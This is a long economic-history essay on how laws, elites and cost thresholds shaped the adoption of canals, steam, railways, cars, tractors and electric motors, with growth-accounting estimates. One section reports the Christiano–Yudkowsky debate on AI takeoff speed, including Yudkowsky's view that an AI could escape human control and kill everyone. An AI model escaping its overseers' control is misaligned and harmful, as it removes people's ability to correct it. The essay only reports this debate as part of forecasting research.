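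The effect on transport is easier to see. By 1840 Britain had about 20,000 miles of turnpike road and 4,000 miles of canal. Works in Progress reports that moving a ton of goods one mile by road cost 1.2 shillings in 1700 and 0.7 in 1800, at constant prices. Moving it by navigable river cost only 0.12 shillings in 1700, which explains why investors were keen to extend waterways to towns that lacked them.

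Parliament had standardised the procedure by the early 1700s, more than half a century before Arkwright built his mill at Cromford, and landowners used it chiefly to raise their own incomes. The old order itself therefore made Britain's institutions ready for the new technology. This rules out any version of the preemption hypothesis in which the machines came first and the law was changed afterwards to suit them. A version is still possible in which landowners built a legal tool for their own purposes and canal and railway promoters then used it to create a different economy.

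### Credible commitment and its critics

The best-known argument for the importance of 1688 is that it made property safer, which seems odd because Parliament was itself overriding property rights. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, started from the problem of lending to a king. A king may promise to repay and even intend to, but in a war that threatens his throne he gains more by keeping the money than by protecting his reputation. Lenders know this, so they lend little or charge high interest. The king can borrow cheaply only if somebody else can stop him from defaulting.

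The early Stuart kings could break the terms of their loans. In 1617 James I used threats to borrow nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. After 1688 the Crown could change the terms of a loan only with the consent of Parliament, which represented the sort of people who made loans. Parliament set aside specific taxes to pay the interest. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and from 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's borrowing.

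Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that a government that could not cheat its creditors could not easily seize other people's property either, and that private lending grew alongside public debt as people came to trust this. They are cautious about linking these financial changes to industrialisation, and concede that England might have industrialised under the Stuarts, only more slowly.

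Later research has weakened the financial evidence. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, an article that borrows the earlier title, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Interest rates moved with wars and political scares for much of the eighteenth century. If lenders had recognised a binding commitment, they took a long time to lower their rates in response. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that critics have weakened the original account but argues that 1688 was still a real break because of a different set of constitutional reforms.

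The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey denies that English property rights were very insecure before 1688. In *Why Neo-Institutionalism Can't Explain the Modern World* (McCloskey 2010), she argues that courts had enforced them for centuries and that the Stuarts confiscated little. Their governments spent at most 2.4 per cent of national income. She puts the four forced loans of 1604–25 far too high, at 1 per cent of the income earned over those years. They came to about £385,000, or roughly 1 per cent of a single year's income, which strengthens her argument. She also objects that the money the government borrowed after 1688 paid for war with France, and that military success is not economic growth. Evidence that English productivity began rising before 1688 adds to the doubt that the political changes of that year caused growth.

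Mokyr (2008), in *The Institutional Origins of the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that secure property helps trade but argues that new machines require something different. A country whose techniques never change can prosper if everyone keeps what they have, but a country adopting railways must be able to take land from owners who don't want to sell. He also doubts that the courts mattered much in daily business. The two main civil courts heard a sixth as many cases in 1750 as in 1670, and of nearly 12,000 patents issued between 1770 and 1850, 257 led to litigation. Merchants and manufacturers relied mostly on reputation. A patent covering the whole kingdom cost around £300, and Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule, although Parliament later voted him a reward.

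Mokyr's distinction resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Owners in eighteenth-century Britain were fairly safe from the king but not from Parliament, which could take their land for a canal as long as it paid them. Security against the Crown probably made people more willing to invest, but much of that security predated 1688. Britain's more unusual advantage was that it could lawfully override one owner without making the others fear for their property.

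### When rulers block a technology

None of this explains why a ruling class would allow a change that might end its rule. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an answer in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). A ruler who taxes the economy gains when a new technology makes it richer. But the technology may also create rivals, gather workers in cities or break up the arrangements that keep him in power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this danger the political replacement effect.

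Their model runs over many periods, but a single period is enough to show the choice. The ruler permits the technology if

q₁(V + G) ≥ q₀V

V is the value to him of staying in power, G is the extra revenue from the technology, q₀ is his chance of survival if he blocks it, and q₁ is his chance if he lets it in. The results below use invented values of 100 for V and 20 for G.

| Ruler's position | q₀ | q₁ | Value of blocking | Value of permitting | Choice |
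|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.99 | 0.97 | 99 | 116 | Permit |
| Few rivals, but vulnerable to change | 0.90 | 0.60 | 90 | 72 | Block |
| Strongly contested | 0.40 | 0.50 | 40 | 60 | Permit |

A secure ruler can allow a new technology and enjoy the revenue, because it hardly affects his hold on power. A ruler with strong competitors also allows it, because his subjects will otherwise replace him with somebody who promises growth. A ruler between these extremes, who is safe now but would not be after the change, has the most reason to block it.

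Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Austria and Russia, whose monarchs feared that railways would bring revolution. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to allow steam railways. His successor's government licensed one soon after he died in 1835, and trains were running outside Vienna by 1837, seven years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. In Russia the finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways, and St Petersburg had no line to Moscow until 1851. That delay was long enough to matter, but Russia was also poor and thinly settled, so a private company might not have built the line much sooner even without Kankrin's opposition.

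A smaller Austrian case helps distinguish a ruler's fear of losing power from a guild's protection of its members' incomes. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild in Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered member. According to *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997), the suit failed once Thonet's workshop received the status of an imperial privileged factory. Bentwood furniture threatened the guild but not the emperor, whereas the Ottoman sultans had more to fear from the printing press because they had depended on religious scholars for their legitimacy.

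The model assumes that rulers judge the threat correctly. Preemption is most likely when they misjudge it, for example when landowners vote for a canal without foreseeing how it will affect their influence.

### The British state and the machine breakers

Britain's rulers had to choose between machines and the people who fought them. Mokyr explains why the fighters were usually workers. The owner of an outdated water mill could sell it, take the loss and buy a steam engine, as many in Lancashire did. A craftsman could not sell his skill and was often too old to learn another. Nor could he register an objection in the market, where a person can decline to buy a machine but cannot stop a neighbour from using one. So he turned to politics. Mokyr writes the decision about a new technique as a weighted sum:

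G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the market outcome, G_D the decision of an authorised body such as a parliament or court, and G_V the result of a popular vote. Much of the conflict over technology is about how to weight these three, since each side wants the decision made by the process in which it expects to win.

English woollen workers tried to increase β by asking Parliament to enforce old statutes that regulated their trade, including a 1551 ban on gig mills, machines that raised the nap on cloth. Parliament instead suspended the statutes in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. A 1769 law had already made destroying mills a capital crime, and it also punished damage to mine engines or the fences around newly enclosed land. After rioters wrecked cotton machinery in Lancashire in 1779, magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying machines in England would only drive them to other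 countries.

The Luddites, who began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, therefore had few legal protections left to invoke. By the summer of 1812 the government had sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. In Yorkshire the attackers were mainly croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. In January 1813 judges at York sentenced 17 men to hang for murder, an attack on a mill and robbery. The historian E. P. Thompson cites figures showing that between 1806 and 1817 Yorkshire's gig mills increased from 5 to 72 and its mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462.

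The repression is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model of a secure ruler, but it is not a strong test of that model, because ministers were at war with Napoleon and terrified of revolution, and would have sent troops against almost any armed crowd. The repeal of 1809 is better evidence. No emergency forced it, and members of Parliament heard the workers' case before deciding in favor of the machines.

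The elite were less united when machines cost landowners money. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which took away their main winter work. Parishes supported the unemployed from a tax on local property, so a machine that saved one farmer's wages could raise his neighbours' taxes. Some magistrates urged farmers to give up the machines, which annoyed the government in London. The government hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500, but many farmers still gave up their machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. The labourers were the least organised of the machine breakers, and they succeeded largely because some of the local elite also stood to gain from getting rid of the machines.

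### Laws that lagged behind

British law also obstructed new enterprises, at least on paper. From 1720 until 1825, the Bubble Act barred people from forming companies with transferable shares unless the Crown or Parliament approved. Until 1844, investors could not set up a company simply by registering it. General limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they put in, came only in 1855–56, long after most cotton spinning had moved into factories.

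That sequence suggests that manufacturers did not badly need the reform. Early mills were cheap enough for a few partners to finance from savings, loans from relatives and past profits. Canals and railways needed large sums from many investors, but their promoters obtained an Act of Parliament anyway to get the land, and the same Act could create the company. Prosecutors almost never used the Bubble Act in the eighteenth century. Most manufacturers remained in partnerships for decades even after 1856.

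Banking law is more likely to have been the binding limit. Until 1826 no English bank except the Bank of England could have more than six partners. The number of country banks still grew from about a dozen in 1750 to 370 in 1800, according to Mokyr, but they were small and many failed during crises. The limit on partners therefore also hurt manufacturers whose banks failed, even though it applied only to banks.

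The Locomotive Acts are the most notorious laws against a machine. The Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on the roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a man to walk ahead with a red flag. Steam carriages had already failed a generation earlier, though people often blame the Act for their failure. In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran a regular service between Gloucester and Cheltenham with carriages built by Goldsworthy Gurney, but it lasted about four months. On the road from Liverpool to Prescot, the turnpike trust proposed to charge a steam carriage 48 shillings, against 4 for a stagecoach. A committee of the House of Commons recommended fairer tolls, but the House of Lords rejected the bill to introduce them.

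Those tolls were a real legal obstacle, imposed by trusts that Parliament had created to improve transport. But steam carriages would probably have failed commercially in Britain under any law, because they were heavy and unreliable and had to compete with railways from the 1830s. They did not become common in France or the United States either, though neither country had a red flag law.

For the petrol car, by contrast, the law was almost certainly a tighter limit than the technology for a few years. French firms were selling cars by the early 1890s, but Britain still regulated light cars under rules that Parliament had written for heavy traction engines and did not relax until 1896. This delayed the car in Britain by perhaps five years, rather than the full thirty between the Act of 1865 and the relaxation.

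### Flexible and rigid law

A five-year delay would matter far more if the economy were changing faster, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Flexible Law Wins* on Overcoming Bias. He expects another growth mode within about a century, in which the world economy would double every few weeks, and thinks the changeover might take only five years. The place that invents the key technology would have an advantage, as would places with the right inputs and strong demand. But the new activity would soon break existing rules almost everywhere, so it would grow first where people could act without permission or persuade a few officials to change the law quickly. Those officials would also have to commit to the change, because investors would ignore a concession that the next government could withdraw.

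The two requirements conflict, because a legislature that can change a rule in a month can change it back just as quickly. Britain's local Acts partly met both. Promoters could get an Act in a single session, and it then gave them rights that courts would uphold and that other people had planned around. Hanson's growth forecast is speculative, but his legal point does not depend on the economy doubling every few weeks.

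Anderlini, Immordino and colleagues (2012), in *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, modelled the same tension. Lawmakers choose how lenient to be towards a technology that is useful but harms bystanders, as early railways did when their sparks set fire to crops. Under flexible law they decide after they see whether inventors have succeeded. Under rigid law they must fix one rule beforehand and keep it. The public's gain from each unit of leniency is

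ϑ = A²/4 − λ

where A is the technology's productivity and λ the harm it does. If ϑ is negative, the best rule after the fact is a strict one, and if it is positive, a lenient one. Inventors invest more when they expect leniency.

At an early stage ϑ is negative for both the old technology and its improved successor, but closer to zero for the successor. Flexible lawmakers will therefore be strict with either technology, and inventors, who foresee this, do little research. Rigid lawmakers can do better by promising leniency in advance, because they can't go back on it. At an intermediate stage the law should still be strict with the old technology but not with the new one. Flexible law then does better, because no single rule suits both. Once ϑ is positive for both, the two systems give the same result.

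The British rules for road vehicles had the intermediate problem, because they set the same speed limit for a ten-ton traction engine and a light car. But the model assumes that lawmakers care only about the public's welfare and that nobody lobbies them, so it leaves out much of what happened in Britain. Anderlini and colleagues consider it too simple to predict how real legal systems behave. They also cite a model by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn in which flexible law slows new technology, because owners of the old technology can more easily get protection when lawmakers have more discretion.

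Comin and Hobijn's point is a serious problem for Hanson, because a small group of officials who can quickly allow a technology can just as quickly ban it. Whether flexible law helps or hinders a new machine depends on whom lawmakers listen to. The British Parliament gave canal promoters the powers they asked for, but when woollen workers asked it to enforce the laws that protected them, it repealed those laws.

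## How gradual improvement leads to sudden replacement

When Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes in 1809, clothiers became free to use gig mills but did not have to. Once a machine is legal, each potential user compares its cost with that of his current method. Almost nobody buys a machine that does the same job at twice the cost. After years of improvement it may cost only 50% more than the old method, and still almost nobody buys it. The improvement has little effect on anyone's work until the two costs are close, and then most users want to switch at about the same time.

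### A worked example

Suppose that a new method costs twice as much as the old one and gets 5 per cent cheaper every year, while the cost of the old method stays the same. After t years the ratio of the new cost to the old is

R(t) = 2 × 0.95^t

The two methods cost the same when R = 1, which happens after ln 2 / −ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. Users will switch at different times. A user who pays high wages may gain from the machine while it still costs 10 per cent more than the old method on average, while one who lives far from a repair shop may wait until it costs 10 per cent less. If the values of R at which users switch are spread evenly between 1.1 and 0.9, the first user switches after 11.7 years and the last after 15.6.

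| Year | Cost ratio | Share of users who have switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0% |
| 12 | 1.08 | 10% |
| 13 | 1.03 | 37% |
| 14 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 87% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 100% |

A count of the machines in use would show nothing for eleven years and then a complete replacement in four, but someone following the price could have forecast the switch a decade ahead. The preemption hypothesis depends on the old order responding too late, and in a case like this the old order would have had plenty of warning if somebody was watching the price.

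The time between the first switch and the last is ln(h/l) / −ln(1 − g), where h and l are the highest and lowest switching ratios and g is the fraction by which the cost falls each year. If the ratios range from 1.5 down to 0.5, replacement takes 21 years. With the table's narrower range, but a machine that gets 20 per cent cheaper each year, it takes eleven months.

The example also assumes that nobody already owns equipment. An owner who has paid for his old machine can't get that money back, so he compares the full cost of the new method with only the running cost of the old. If running costs are 60 per cent of the old method's full cost, he waits until R falls to 0.6, which takes 23.5 years. Owners whose machines wear out before then will switch sooner. If machines last twenty years and their ages are evenly mixed, half wear out in the decade after the costs become equal, and the owners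 of the other half all scrap theirs at about the same time. A craftsman also can't recover what he spent on learning his skill, and he may accept lower pay to keep using it, which makes the old method cheaper and postpones the switch further.

### Coal and the steam engine

The steam engine had many rivals, and it became cheaper than each of them at a different time. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) gives the thermal efficiency of successive engines, which is the share of the coal's energy they turned into work. The last column below converts these figures into the amount of coal used, assuming 30 megajoules per kilogram.

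| Engine | Date | Efficiency | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | about 1750 | 0.5% | 18 kg |
| Watt | 1800 | 2% | 4.5 kg |
| Corliss | 1850 | 10% | 0.9 kg |
| Later steam engines | 1900 | 20% | 0.45 kg |

Over the whole period, the coal needed for a given amount of work fell by about 2.4 per cent a year. Watt's engine used a quarter as much coal as Newcomen's, so it was worth installing at the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which were far from the coalfields and got their coal by sea. Boulton and Watt charged the mine owners a third of the money they saved on fuel. Colliery owners had little to save, and many went on buying Newcomen engines. From the 1780s Watt also sold a version that turned a shaft, which brought steam power into cotton mills and breweries.

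High-pressure engines made the next uses of steam possible, at first because they were small. Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 wasted a lot of coal, but it was small enough to pull a load along a track, which no Watt engine could do. Fuel economy mattered more in the factory engines that the American George Corliss patented in 1849. It mattered most at sea, where every ton of coal displaced a ton of cargo. In the 1860s the Liverpool shipowner Alfred Holt used compound engines, which expanded the same steam twice, to carry cargo profitably to China. Sailing ships kept some of the longest bulk routes into the twentieth century.

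Steam therefore replaced its rivals one use at a time over a century and a half, which is one reason its effect on national productivity came late. In 1850, cotton mills had run on steam for sixty years, yet an owner of sailing ships could still conclude, correctly for the moment, that his trade was safe.

### The replacement of horses

Watt defined the horsepower to help sell his engines, and DeLong notes that he pitched them as replacements for horses, not as a way to make horses more productive. On some routes, steam replaced horses quickly. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what horses can teach us about human work, reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway opened, and only one by 1833. But trains took people and goods only as far as the station, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The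 number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The petrol engine could do the local work too. Ford sold the Model T for $850 in 1908 and for under $300 by the mid-1920s. Americans had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and some 8 million by 1920. Farms changed much more slowly. In 1940 only 24 per cent of American farms had a tractor, and only 5 per cent had tractors but no horses or mules. A majority still had animals and no tractor. The American horse population had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960.

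Part of the delay was technical. Early tractors could plough, but until the mid-1920s most could not work between rows of growing corn or cotton, and they ran on steel wheels until rubber tyres arrived in the 1930s. Horses and mules also became cheaper to feed, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Farmers already owned their animals, and the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whom the essay quotes, found that many kept them after buying machines. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

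Cheaper hay could not keep horses in use indefinitely, as the essay shows with a small example. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with both should have the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, he is better off without the horse, despite its comparative advantage.

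Railways replaced horses in only one task, and over eighty years they created more work for horses than they destroyed. It was therefore reasonable for a 1915 tractor sales booklet to assure farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The prediction was wrong because cars, lorries and tractors eventually replaced horses in nearly every task.

### Surveys of jumps in performance

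In these cases the machines mostly improved in small steps. Sometimes a machine's performance itself jumps. In two surveys, researchers tried to find out how often this happens.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it arrived 95 years early. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from it.

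In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reports that the group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and they affected 12 of the trends, or 32 per cent. The events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

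The researchers describe the 32 per cent as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because they looked for trends that seemed likely to. The size of a jump also depends on which curve we extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Several of the jumps came from a threshold like the one in the worked example, but in range instead of cost. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then sixteen years of steady improvement had made them about four times as fast as a liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped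 in one day. The missile is an even clearer case, since a rocket that coasts across an ocean has to start at several thousand miles an hour. Grace points out that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

A jump in performance often had little social effect. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Eli Whitney's cotton gin is far more famous, but it produced no robust jump, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it. The printing press produced no robust jump either, though the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. A lasting change in the rate of improvement can matter more than a single jump, and it is easier to miss at first.

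In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed the discontinuities in 12 of the technologies (24 per cent) as big. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this up to about a 10 per cent chance of such a discontinuity over a technology's lifetime.

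Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are much weaker. For most entries he read the Wikipedia article and used his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. The list is also uneven, since robotics and condoms each count as one technology, and a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two surveys overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere had classed seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. That roughly agrees with his guess of a third, but seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The two surveys can establish little more than that large jumps are probably uncommon but not extremely rare.

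One reader of Sempere's essay objected that, with enough archival work, almost anything looks continuous on some graph, including the industrial revolution. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. European shipbuilders had improved their ships for centuries, but the Aztecs had seen none of that progress when the Spanish arrived.

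### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated whether a weaker version of a powerful technology always comes first, and whether that makes its effect on society gradual. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of most things is easier to build, and that somebody will build it first if it is worth having. He therefore expected AI to be very powerful, and to have already changed the world, before it became incredibly powerful. As a test of gradual takeoff, he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. AI Impacts estimates that even the industrial revolution was gradual by this test. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

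Yudkowsky accepts that there are always precursors, but in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need have even 10 per cent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile that almost did. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing until something stops it if each produces 1.001. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. Chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its ordinary rate until an AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

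Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to produce a useful species, whereas companies will spend enormous sums to make AI useful and will sell each improvement as it arrives. Data from AI Impacts partly support him. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other measures. This is roughly what we'd expect if progress is smoother where people work hardest to improve the thing being measured. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because they produced a jump even though the Manhattan Project was a huge effort aimed directly at the result.

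Much of the dispute depends on whether old and new methods add together or compete for the same job. Christiano treats research as the sum of human and AI contributions. If the human part grows 3 per cent a year, and the AI part starts at 1 per cent of the total and doubles every year, total output grows at about 4 per cent a year at the start, 10 per cent after three years and 37 per cent after six. That is fast, but it gives people several years of warning. If a user instead picks whichever method is cheaper, as in the worked example, the new method contributes almost nothing until it becomes the cheaper one. Yudkowsky's examples have a threshold of that kind, but he did not show that AI research has one.

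The two later made forecasts that could be tested. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both had thought gold unlikely, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The result is evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but a weaker system did come first, when a Google system reached the silver standard in 2024.

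Yudkowsky now relies less on sudden thresholds in his argument. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that feedback loops, in which AIs build smarter AIs, often cause thresholds, but that the book's argument that AI would cause human extinction does not depend on a threshold.

The Liverpool coaches show that a new technology can replace a trade suddenly even when a weaker version has existed for years. By 1830, locomotives had been hauling coal at collieries for nearly two decades without harming the coach owners, but the coaches were then replaced within three years. Replacing English horses as a whole took most of a century, because railways created other work for them. Christiano's account better fits the overall decline in horses, while Yudkowsky's better fits the experience of people whose trade is the next to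 be replaced.

Christiano also allows for a sudden change that depends more on people than on machines. He thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people at first will not or cannot use AI to speed up AI research, and later become willing. The same applies to a ban in one country while engineers elsewhere keep improving the machine. If a government lifted such a ban in year 30 of the worked example, the new method would cost 43 per cent as much as the old one, and even owners who had already paid for their old equipment would have reason to switch at once.

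## Why adoption takes decades to raise productivity

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway ruined the coach trade on its route within three years, but it made almost no difference to how much the average British worker produced. New technologies usually take decades to have a visible effect on productivity, or output per worker or per hour. Much of the delay occurs because a new technology is at first too small a part of the economy to change the average, and much of the rest is the time people need to reorganise their work around it.

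### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. A technology contributes partly because workers get more of the equipment, and partly because the industry that supplies it becomes more efficient. In percentage points a year, its contribution is

C = s·k + q·a

where s is the share of national income that the equipment earns for its owners, k the yearly growth of that equipment per worker, q the sector's share of national output, and a the yearly growth of the sector's efficiency, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. The method assumes that what equipment earns is a fair measure of what it adds to production.

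*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses this method to estimate how much steam contributed to British economic growth. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year, but the railways earned only 0.6 per cent of national income, so this investment added just 0.14 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Efficiency gains in the railways, which produced 1 per cent of output, added another 0.02 points. The total was about a sixth of a percentage point a year, during one of the greatest building booms in British history.

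The same arithmetic produces a long delay even when a technology spreads at a constant rate. Suppose new equipment at first earns 0.1 per cent of national income, and each unit keeps earning the same amount. Suppose also that the amount of equipment per worker grows by 15 per cent a year, while income per worker grows by 2 per cent.

| Year | Equipment's share of income | Contribution to yearly growth |
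|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.015 points |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.05 points |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.17 points |
| 30 | 3.7% | 0.55 points |

For the first ten years, a new technology's contribution to growth is too small for statisticians to detect reliably. After thirty years, it could account for a quarter or more of a modern country's growth, even though the equipment has spread no faster than before.

### Steam, electricity and computers

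Crafts estimated how many percentage points steam added to yearly growth in output per worker in each of five periods. The estimates include both railways and stationary engines in mines and mills.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
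| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The national figures he uses imply that British output per worker grew by about 0.4 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 1.15 per cent from 1831 to 1873. Steam accounted for perhaps a twentieth of the growth in the earlier period and a quarter in the later one.

Steam contributed little to productivity at first because there were few engines. In 1830 Britain had 160,000 horsepower of steam, the same as it got from water, and the engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Mill owners went on adding water wheels for decades afterwards. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870 better engines had cut this to £8, and Britain had more than 2 million horsepower of steam, though almost half of it was still in mines and cotton mills.

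Crafts estimated the gain from cheaper steam by calculating how much more it would have cost to run the engines in use at one date at an earlier date's cost per horsepower. At constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of national income. Spread over forty years, this substantial saving added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

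These estimates leave out any benefit to people who did not pay for steam. Crafts thinks there was little such benefit before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals already served Manchester and Birmingham. Later engines ran more steadily and led manufacturers to concentrate in large towns, while steamships made trade cheaper. Including these benefits would probably make the late peak higher without moving it earlier. Growth accounting also can't show how Britain would have fared without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

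In the United States, computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, far more than steam ever did in Britain. By 1996–2001 they were contributing 1.79 points. Part of the gap between computers and steam comes from measurement, since American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements and nobody has done quite the same for steam engines. Crafts's estimate of this effect would reduce the 1974–1990 figure to about half a point, still above steam's highest contribution.

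In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same kind of calculation to steam, electricity and computers and concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. Steam had its greatest effect on growth 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent of 1769, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

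Those lags suggest that societies were getting faster at using new technologies, but their starting dates are not equivalent. The lag for steam starts with Watt's patent, which improved an engine already in use, while the lag for electricity starts with a commercial power station, a finished system with customers. Steam took about 140 years to reach its peak effect if we count from Newcomen's engine of 1712, and electricity took almost 90 if we count from Michael Faraday's first generator in 1831. Steam is slower either way, but the starting points differ too much to derive a precise rate of acceleration from these two cases.

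### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) by pointing out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's later work, reports that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899.

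Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories were powered before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were working. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

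Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. For years afterwards, most factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

From the mid-1890s, some engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that they could turn off a group that had no work. Giving every machine its own motor was a bigger change. It let manufacturers do without overhead shafts and the heavy walls that supported them, put the whole factory on one floor, and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

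| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to existing factories. Replacing the old buildings and shafts did not pay while they were still serviceable. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, once companies had built large power stations and regional networks. Investment was strong in the 1920s, and many firms could design new factories around electric motors.

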